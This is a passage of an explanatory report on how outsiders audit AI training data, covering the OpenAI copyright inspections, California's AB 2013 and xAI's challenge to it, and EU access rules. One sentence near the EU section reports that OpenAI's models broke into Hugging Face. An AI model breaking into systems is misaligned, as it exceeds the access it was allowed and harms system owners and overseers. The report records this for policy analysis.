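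Both are encouraging for auditors, but neither involved searching the training corpus of a large commercial language model. A recommendation system's records are fairly regular, for example listing which user saw which item. A corpus of trillions of tokens contains copies with small differences, text in many formats and documents that filters have partly cut. An auditor who can't look at the text may not realise that the way the company stored line breaks is making her program miss most copies of a book.

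Remote analysis also requires trust. The company could refuse to run an awkward program, or run it on a cleaned-up version of the corpus. An auditor who received only a number would be in much the same position as the probe that received only a yes or a no. The company also faces a risk, because answers that are harmless individually can reveal more when combined. If auditors could ask about every page of a website, they could work out which pages the company had collected. The company would probably want to limit the number of questions or add random noise to the answers.

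Inserted texts avoid part of this difficulty because the developer has already decided to make them public. An auditor could send the company a new membership test to run on the inserted and held-out texts. The company would return a score for each text without making its token probabilities public. If it released the assignment record only after returning the scores, the people running the test would also find it harder to adjust the scores, provided they didn't already have the record.

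## Inspection of training data in copyright lawsuits

Copyright lawsuits have forced AI companies to open training data to their opponents. In the United States, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. Authors and publishers need discovery because they must first prove that a developer used their work, as Matulionyte explains in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*.

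The main example is a group of suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Hendrix (2026) gives the history in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued both companies that December. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases went to one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein, who must decide whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, a US exception that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang has handled many of the arguments over evidence.

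### The inspection terms

In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of Sarah Silverman and other authors inspect its training data for their copyright suit in California. This was the first such agreement, and Futurism reports that OpenAI had never before let an outside party view the data. The representatives would work in a secure room in San Francisco, on a computer with no internet access.

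The Times and the Daily News agreed to similar terms with OpenAI, and Judge Wang approved them on 4 October 2024. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) required inspectors to use a laptop connected only to the computer that held the data. They had to give five days' notice and come during office hours, though their programs could run overnight. Each inspector had to sign a confidentiality agreement, show photo identification and sign a log on entering and leaving. The data was for "attorneys' eyes only", a label that normally excludes clients, so a novelist suing on similar terms probably couldn't search for her book herself, though she could send an expert.

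Inspectors could not bring in phones, cameras or storage devices. They took notes on a separate computer and could take the notes with them at the end of the day. The notes could include the number of matches, match scores and file names, but no training text. OpenAI could watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copied anything. An inspector who wanted an extract for a court filing had to save it in a special folder with its exact location. OpenAI then had seven business days to supply the extract or object, and the court would settle any remaining dispute.

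The publishers had to pay for any software they added, but the order did not divide the larger costs. In practice, OpenAI built the search system, and the publishers paid their own lawyers and experts.

Microsoft and Anthropic later accepted much of the same wording. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) approved Microsoft's terms in March 2025. Anthropic's terms are in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data* (2025), which the two sides filed in a California suit over books.

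| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Data used to train the relevant models | Data used to post-train OpenAI's models | For the two sides to agree |
| Place | OpenAI's San Francisco offices, or a secure location it chose | A secure location Microsoft chose | Anthropic's San Francisco offices, or a secure location it chose |
| Notice of inspectors' names | 5 business days | 5 business days | 3 days |
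| Notice for extra software | 7 days | 7 days | 5 days |
| Time to supply an extract or object | 7 business days | 7 business days | 5 business days |

Microsoft's terms cover only post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users, because the company maintains that it took no part in the other stages. The publishers reserved the right to challenge that position.

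These terms gave inspectors more than remote analysis would, because an expert whose search found almost nothing could open the files and see why.

### Who should do the searching

The New York inspection began in October 2024. On 1 November, The New York Times, Daily News and OpenAI sent Judge Wang a joint letter giving each side's account of it. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, through which they had lost many hours of access. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some software, installed other software late or badly, and shut down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days on the work and were "nowhere near done".

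OpenAI replied that no precedent existed for searching several hundred terabytes of unstructured text. It had built a powerful virtual machine (a simulated computer running on larger hardware), loaded the data and installed hundreds of tools. It wrote that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly and that the publishers' consultants had probably caused the failures by overwhelming the file system with malformed searches. The disruptions stopped once the consultants managed their use better. OpenAI also pointed out that the data had been available since June. The publishers blamed their delay in inspecting it on the negotiations over terms, but OpenAI described the final terms as effectively the ones it had offered months earlier.

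The technical complaints reflected a disagreement about who should do the search. The publishers had supplied the titles, web addresses and full text of their articles, and they wanted OpenAI to state which ones it had used for each model. OpenAI answered that it couldn't easily identify particular content, so it had let the publishers look for themselves, as the rules of discovery allow. It also objected to the scale of the publishers' formal questions, which covered nearly 20 million works and came to almost 500 million separate requests, or about 25 for each work.

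### The erased search results

On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes the publishers' letter to the court. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer tell where in the training data their articles had appeared. They had to redo a week's work by their experts and lawyers. In the letter, they wrote that they had no reason to believe OpenAI had erased the data on purpose.

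OpenAI disputed that account. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, the company attributed the loss to a configuration change that the publishers had requested, and denied that anything was permanently lost. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an expert could recover every results file but be unable to use the files without knowing which dataset each came from.

*OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, a TechCrunch article by Kyle Wiggers, reports that the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data since 1 November. If the earlier 27 person-days were eight hours each, the total by the third week of November was over 360 hours. The publishers still had no full list of their works in the data. These figures come from the publishers and exclude whatever OpenAI spent.

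In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their central claim, that for two years OpenAI concealed tools that could search both its training data and ChatGPT's output for the publishers' content. They also accused it of deleting conversation logs. They filed the motion after questioning an OpenAI employee under oath. Redactions cover most of that testimony in the public documents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

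If the claim is true, much of the work in the secure room was unnecessary, and OpenAI's 2024 statement that it couldn't easily find particular content was misleading. The public can't judge this yet, because the visible filings don't show what kind of search tool OpenAI had. Finding one web address in a few seconds is much easier than matching 20 million articles, including partial copies, across hundreds of terabytes.

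### What the inspections established

In the November 2024 letter, the publishers wrote that they had found millions of their works in the training data. In its half of the letter, OpenAI referred to "millions of hits". An article copied by several websites could produce several hits, so the number of distinct works may be smaller.

By late 2026, OpenAI was mainly arguing that its use of the articles was lawful. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), from the lawsuit-tracking site PayAuthors, summarises a brief in which the company calls training on articles transformative, meaning that it put them to a new kind of use. In the brief, OpenAI also says it filtered out the publishers' own domains, and it disputes who owns millions of the articles. Filtering by domain wouldn't remove copies on other sites, so this claim doesn't contradict the publishers' searches.

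The publishers' brief alleges that OpenAI's software stripped copyright notices from over 99% of the articles at issue, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). That figure probably depends on inspection, because calculating it would require comparing the stored text with the originals. Several other allegations appear to rest on internal messages and testimony, including the claims that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine and later secretly ran a web crawler for OpenAI. An inspector looking only at the finished corpus might never have learned where those pages came from.

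Inspection also depends on what the developer has kept. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had removed two datasets containing books from LibGen, a pirate library, in July 2022, a year before the first of the authors sued, and had since recovered the versions used for GPT-3. It added that GPT-3.5 was the last model trained on LibGen books. The authors wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets. *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets* reports that Judge Wang considered the company's internal messages about the deletion crucial because OpenAI claimed to have acted in good faith.

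Neither side needed the training data to show what the models could reproduce. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that the authors' expert got 437 word-for-word passages from 43 of 212 books out of the models. Microsoft's Copilot logs contained no such passages for 202 titles. Both results can be right, because the expert was looking for memorised text and ordinary users mostly aren't.

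### The order to produce chat logs

Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the publishers could look for copies of their articles. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy*, OpenAI objected that people entrust ChatGPT with some of the most personal parts of their lives. Judge Wang extended the order so that the authors' lawyers would receive the conversations too. In a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) complained that she had refused to suspend the order while Judge Stein considered the company's objections.

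The court ordered OpenAI to produce ChatGPT conversation logs in discovery, ruling that the privacy of users, who were not parties to the case, did not prevent production once OpenAI had removed their identities. The logs record what ChatGPT wrote, not what it trained on. OpenAI's expert later found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000.

### A list of titles instead of the data

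In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement came with a public, searchable list of about 480,000 titles. Authors could look up their books in a minute, without hiring an expert, signing a confidentiality agreement or travelling to San Francisco.

The list resembles the yes-or-no access that Shen and colleagues describe, but it covers what Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, not what it trained on. Shen and colleagues note that a disclosure of training data can be wrong by including texts the developer never used or by omitting texts it did use. The works list served its purpose well, which was to determine who would be paid, but as a guide to Anthropic's training data it could be wrong in both ways. Anthropic may never have trained on some of the downloaded books. The list also left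 out books without a timely US copyright registration, and it didn't cover the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

### What a court can compel

Courts have powers that an invited auditor lacks. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access, but a judge can grant a plaintiff's request over the company's objections. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes a California order that required OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset rather than only let opponents view it in a locked room. Lawyers can also question employees under oath, and a company that hides or destroys evidence risks penalties.

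A court can order inspection only after somebody sues, and only of evidence that bears on the claims. This often happens too late for some tests. The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its experts first searched the training data ten months later, long after OpenAI had trained the models in question. A search at that stage can show that a novel was in the corpus, but it is too late to hold matching texts out of training to measure how much the model memorised.

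Few of the findings reach the public. Companies regard the make-up of their training data as a trade secret, and the inspectors' notes are as confidential as the data itself. The protective order also bars recipients of confidential material from disclosing it except as the order allows. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic even after the company had removed much of the evidence, but an expert witness in the New York case can't publish even a conclusion drawn from the confidential data unless it appears in the open part of a filing. Three entire pages of the publishers' brief are redacted, as are the number of web pages crawled and the price OpenAI paid for the Bing index. The full versions of OpenAI's and Microsoft's replies are under seal.

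In September 2026, the parties asked Judge Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix reports that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in early November, and the parties filed the last of their main arguments later that month. The publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In mid-October the request for sanctions was still pending, and the publishers were holding back part of their case against OpenAI until the court ruled on it. A trial would bring more of the evidence into open court, whereas a settlement like Anthropic's would probably leave most of it sealed.

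## California's disclosure law and xAI's trade-secret challenge

California requires every developer that offers a generative AI system to the public there to describe its training data on its website. The law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days earlier, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it, arguing that the description would reveal trade secrets.

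### What developers must publish

AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop each system before they release or substantially update it. The law covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022 and makes no exception for small companies or open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts only systems used solely for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence.

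The summary must address twelve topics, which *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes from a court order in the case. The table's middle column gives xAI's position from *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and the last column suggests how an auditor could use a specific answer.

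| Topic | What xAI calls secret | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | The answer | Search a named collection for a book or a benchmark |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | The answer | Look for gaps between the data and the advertised use |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | The answer | Estimate roughly how diluted one text would be |
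| 4. Types of data points | The answer | See whether the corpus includes, say, computer code |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent material | Anything beyond yes or no | Very little, since almost any large corpus has some |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | The answer | Compare with known licensing deals |
| 7 and 8. Personal information, and aggregate information about consumers | Anything beyond yes or no | Decide whether to test for leaks |
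| 9. Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | Anything beyond yes or no | Judge whether copies of a test question would survive |
| 10. Period of collection | Nothing specific | Choose texts too recent to be in the corpus |
| 11. Dates of first use | Nothing specific | Work out which models could have used a dataset |
| 12. Use of synthetic (artificial) data | Anything beyond yes or no | Look for data that imitates a benchmark |

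### How much the summaries reveal

The summaries that companies have published give little detail. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary sorts the data across its systems into broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's limited summary, posted the day after it sued, also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, OpenAI's particularly so.

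Answers like these let an auditor check very little. The novelist learns that OpenAI used public material, which may or may not include a pirated copy of her book. An evaluator can't tell whether a benchmark leaked into the training data, since public internet data could include any page that quotes it. The date when data collection for a particular model ended would be more useful than a starting date of 2018.

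AI researchers who support the law told the appeals court that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination and personal information, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). That is true, but a summary as general as OpenAI's leaves both nearly as hard to detect.

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in laws of this kind. A law may require less than its goals call for (a specification gap), leave compliance largely to the developer (an enforcement gap), or produce disclosures that change neither what developers do nor what the public understands (an impact gap). AB 2013 seems open to at least the first two criticisms. Legislators wanted Californians to make informed decisions about AI products, but learning that two chatbots were both trained on the public internet doesn't help anyone choose between them.

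Enforcement is also uncertain. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI. But officials can't tell whether a summary is true just by reading it.

Orr objected in October 2026 that such disclosures hide why a developer chose its data. Two of the twelve topics cover purposes, but a developer could answer that it removed poor-quality text to improve the model. xAI asks whether it may simply state that a dataset makes its models more effective, or must explain how it values each dataset.

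Developers reply that more detail would mainly help their competitors. xAI argues that customers care about how well a model works, which they can learn from published test results, and that only rivals have the expertise to exploit a list of sources. xAI and the law's critics both doubt that the summaries help customers, but xAI opposes the disclosure requirement while the critics want more detail. Requiring more detail would also strengthen xAI's claim that the state is forcing it to reveal its secrets.

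### The claim that California is taking xAI's property

Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A sauce recipe that a restaurant shares only with its cooks could qualify, but the fact that the sauce contains tomatoes could not, because any customer can taste them.

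xAI says that its choice of sources, the amount of data, the mixture of different kinds and its cleaning methods all pass. It gives the example of a model for legal work. Many developers would collect rulings from court websites, but one might also use Justia, a less obvious source of legal documents, or assemble briefs that aren't public. A competitor that learned about the extra source would quickly acquire it too. As evidence of secrecy, xAI describes confidentiality agreements, security drills, and rules that give employees access only to the datasets they need and only for as long as they need them.

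From there, the argument takes four steps:

1. Facts about xAI's datasets are trade secrets.
2. Trade secrets are property, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take without compensation.
3. AB 2013 forces xAI to publish these facts, and a published secret is worthless.
4. California offers no compensation, so it can't enforce the law against xAI.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. The case concerned data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to a federal agency. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that the outcome depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect. Publishing the data that the agency had promised to keep secret would have been a taking, but the agency could lawfully publish data that Monsanto submitted after the law had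 changed and the promise had ended.

The dispute is mostly over whether a high-level summary contains any trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that it does. If xAI has invented a rule for filtering web pages, for example, it can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI would need to show why a similar one would harm it more.

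xAI also cites court orders that protect AI training data from disclosure. These are weaker evidence than they look. The New York order, for instance, covers the training text itself, which reveals far more than a summary like OpenAI's.

xAI makes the property claim in two forms. In the bolder one, AB 2013 seizes the secrets outright, as if the state had built a road across the company's land. Hattingh knows of no case in which that argument has succeeded for trade secrets. The more conventional form asks a court to weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the law and the owner's reasonable expectations when it made its investment.

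xAI's best argument may be that it expected to be able to keep its training data secret, since it began developing models in early 2023 and legislators didn't introduce the bill until January 2024. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that Massachusetts couldn't publish tobacco companies' ingredients because the companies had long been allowed to keep them secret, even though nobody had promised them secrecy. But California already requires disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides, and Hattingh argues that nobody starting an AI company in 2023 could assume that regulation wouldn't follow. The argument also looks weaker for Grok 3 and Grok 4, because xAI released both in 2025, after the governor had signed the law, though it may have chosen some of the data earlier.

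### Compelled speech and vague terms

xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's right to stay silent as well as to speak. It argues that the law dictates what developers must say and favours some viewpoints, since it exempts security and military systems but not, for example, a system for creative writing. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to survive. California would have to show a compelling reason for the law and a close fit between that reason and what the law requires.

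California answers that the summaries are facts about a product. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's brief, which calls them "classic commercial speech". Courts let governments regulate commercial speech, such as statements on labels, more freely than other speech. The state also argues that the information helps people judge where a system's biases or limits might come from, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

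xAI's third claim is that the law is too vague. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. This makes the property claim harder to support, because it is hard to show that the law requires companies to disclose secrets if nobody knows how much detail it requires. xAI responds that the uncertainty pushes a cautious company to reveal too much.

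### The ruling and the appeal

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He agreed that the company could sue, partly because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. But a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of winning, and he found that xAI wasn't likely to win on any of its three claims.

xAI's property claim lacked specifics. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals" concerning the industry. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also acknowledged that many companies use overlapping data. The judge accepted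 that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, so a better-documented claim might succeed. xAI would have to describe its secrets well enough to prove that they exist, which risks revealing them, but the confidential filings common in such cases would help.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He rejected the idea that the information is useless to customers. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might reasonably ask whether a model was trained on medical data. But he thought later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law is broader than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning.

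On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and that the twelve topics clarify the phrase "high-level summary."

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. In its September reply brief, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The judges heard the case on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which is a fair question about a law whose list of topics is open-ended. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Meanwhile developers must still post summaries, and the lower court has paused its own proceedings.

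The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the judges apply the strictest test and AB 2013 fails it. Legislators could more easily work around a ruling on trade secrets alone. California's separate AI safety law, SB 53, already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Hattingh objects that, under this approach, companies will remove anything they can plausibly call secret unless somebody has the power to check.

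### How the trade-secret tests might apply to an assignment record

AB 2013 doesn't require developers to insert texts for an audit, and the ruling doesn't address assignment records, but the same two tests suggest how a developer's objection might fare. A claim that the texts themselves are secret would probably fail, because the developer chooses them to be published and they reveal little about how it selected the rest of its training data. A competitor can't build a better model by learning that the developer inserted one passage from a Victorian novel 16 times and left out the next.

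Hattingh observes that companies can defend precise instructions as secrets more easily than general facts. An assignment record is extremely precise, but it describes texts that were never part of the developer's recipe.

The numbers that accompany the texts are more sensitive. If a developer reports that its inserted texts total 100 million tokens and make up 0.01% of the corpus, anyone can calculate that the corpus contains a trillion tokens, and xAI considers the size of its datasets a trade secret. If the developer adds 64 copies of a text before removing duplicates and reports that three survived, that could give competitors a clue to how its duplicate filter works. Schwarzschild and colleagues also want auditors to know when the model trains on the texts, which would show the order in which the developer uses its data.

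If inserted conversations have the same layout and markers as the real ones, publishing them exactly would also show how the developer formats its examples.

A developer could avoid much of this by rounding the figures and inserting plain text after filtering, but the audit then couldn't show whether an ordinary leaked test question would have survived the filters.

A subtler risk is that the assignment record could help outsiders discover the developer's sources. They could use it to calibrate a membership test, then run the test on large collections, such as whole websites, that the developer never listed. xAI cites the tobacco case for the principle that forcing a company to publish information can count towards a taking if the information makes its secrets easier to reverse-engineer. A developer might make the same argument about an assignment record, and it would be more persuasive than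 claiming that the inserted texts are themselves secret. The developer would still need evidence that the tests work well enough on its model to expose something valuable.

If a legislature required assignment records, developers would have a weaker argument about expectations than xAI has now. The rule could be limited to models not yet trained, so developers would know about it before they chose their data. Monsanto lost its claim over the data it submitted with that kind of notice. Developers could still bring the speech claim, and such a law would go beyond AB 2013 by requiring them to change their training data as well as describe it.

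## European rules on access for the public, regulators and researchers

Like California's AB 2013, European Union law requires developers to describe their training data publicly, but it also lets some outsiders see data that companies keep private. The AI Act, passed in 2024, governs access for the public and regulators, while the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, governs access for researchers.

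| Legal basis | Who receives it | What they receive | How the law protects secrets | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Everyone | A summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Asks for size ranges and main sources, not the data | None from OpenAI, Google or xAI by March 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 74(12) | National regulators | The datasets behind a high-risk system | Confidentiality duty (Article 78) | The high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
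| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The EU's AI Office | Documents, answers and access to a general-purpose model | The same duty | First requests for information in August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Internal data that bears on risks to society | Secure environments and a right to object | 49 applications and no access by May 2026 |

### The public summary

A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, such as GPT-5. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who releases one in the EU has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

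The template requires less than campaigners wanted. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticises it for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. Text has three size bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Both Hubble corpora would fall into that band, although each inserted text was five times as concentrated in the smaller corpus. An auditor would therefore learn almost nothing from the band about how diluted a leaked test question was.

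The list of websites is more useful. Developers must name the top 10% of the domains they collected from, ranked by the amount of content. An evaluator could check whether the list includes a site that hosts a benchmark's questions. The novelist could look for a large site known to carry pirated books. But her own small website would probably fall outside the top 10%, and the list wouldn't show which pages the developer kept.

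The largest developers were slow to publish even this much. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and described its data in a single sentence, which named much the same broad categories as its California summary. Google and Mistral, a French developer, listed similar categories for their new models. All three had signed the Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that includes the summary.

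In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz still found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). They graded five summaries that other developers had published, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Apertus, built by a publicly funded Swiss team that had made compliance one of its aims, received top marks throughout. If that team can fill in the template, cost is a weak reason for OpenAI not to. But the grades reward detail and can't establish whether a summary is true.

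Open Future suggests that developers may have stayed silent because they were waiting for enforcement to begin, or because they do not want to show that they all train on much the same public web pages. The second reason is a guess. If it is right, the lists would contain few real secrets, which conflicts with xAI's claim in California that rivals would quickly copy its less obvious sources.

A genuine trade secret wouldn't necessarily exempt a developer from the duty either. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets other laws require disclosure in the public interest, and argues that developers should have to justify secrecy separately for each kind of information. A firm's own filtering method might qualify, for example, but the name of a dataset that anyone can download would not.

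The Commission couldn't punish a developer for a missing summary until 2 August 2026. It can now impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The March count predates that power, so some of the missing summaries may have been published since.

### What regulators can demand

The AI Act gives regulators their widest access to data for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 74(12) lets national authorities get full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, including remotely, when their work requires it. Developers use validation data to adjust a system while building it, and testing data to measure how well the finished system works. An inspector with all three datasets could check whether a hiring tool was trained on too few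 applications from women, or whether its training data included its test cases.

The Act restricts access to source code more than access to data. Under Article 74(13), an authority can demand the code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has found the data, documents and tests insufficient.

There has been little chance to use these powers. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Some countries may need the extra time. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point.

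A company that builds its hiring tool on a general-purpose model from OpenAI can show an inspector the job applications it used to adapt the model, but not OpenAI's training corpus, which it has never held.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, regulates general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it request a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it. If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can use an API or other technical means, ask for source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

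Article 92 mentions the model and its code but not the training data. The office would probably have to request the data as "additional information" under Article 91, and a developer could object that trillions of tokens are more than anyone needs to assess compliance.

Article 78 requires regulators to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The novelist, like anyone else, can file a complaint with the AI Office about a general-purpose model, but she might never learn what the office found.

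The AI Office has begun to use its powers. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, received extra questions. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the office expects developers to have their documentation ready. A request for information is still much milder than an evaluation or a fine.

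Staffing may limit what the office can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 people. The New York Times and the Daily News used 27 person-days just to begin searching OpenAI's data in their lawsuit, so a few inspections of that kind would occupy much of the unit. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had already complained that the EU learned from "a company blog post" that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

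In the meantime, the office depends heavily on what developers write about themselves. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) argues that descriptions of data filtering rest entirely on trust, and that the office would check them only after somebody reports or detects an infringement.

### One researcher's application, step by step

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies covered include Google, Meta, X and LinkedIn (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers can ask these companies directly for data that is already public, such as posts. They need a regulator's approval for internal data.

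DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's application for data from TikTok. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU opened its online portal for data requests. TikTok has its European base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for the final decision. Researchers can also file in their own country, and this team applied through the Dutch regulator, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application to the Irish one.

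Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) lists seven things that applicants must show:

1. They belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They have disclosed who funds the project.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential.
5. They need this data, for this long, to answer their question.
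6. They will study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights, and what the company does about them.
7. They will publish their results free of charge.

The Irish regulator rejected the team's application on 19 February 2026, so TikTok never had to respond. The decision took about 80 working days, the normal limit. The regulator found that the application failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, it found that the team hadn't proved its members' status, said enough about their independence or shown that they could keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in a pilot that rehearsed the procedure, which suggests that newcomers will find it even harder.

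If the regulator had agreed, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the detailed rules for Article 40, requires the regulator to set a date and a method of access. The company might send the researchers a copy of the data, or let them work in a secure environment that they can't take data out of.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the planned safeguards already reduce it. Commercial concerns can justify a safer method of access but don't automatically justify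 a refusal. For instance, if TikTok objected to handing over a copy of its moderation records, the regulator could move the work into a secure environment.

A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the talks fail. The company can also go to court. A legal briefing on Mondaq suggests that a company may have to appeal as soon as the request arrives if it thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing.

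Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver* puts the maximum total for all stages at 175 working days, or nearly nine months. The process can run longer, because a regulator with good reason can take more than 80 days over the application.

Researchers who get access will have some protections that the newspapers' experts lacked when they searched OpenAI's data. Whoever runs the secure environment must provide enough computing power for the project, and the company can't restrict standard analysis software unless the reasoned request allows it. However, researchers can't show the data to peer reviewers, and they must apply again to use it for a second project.

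### Experience since October 2025

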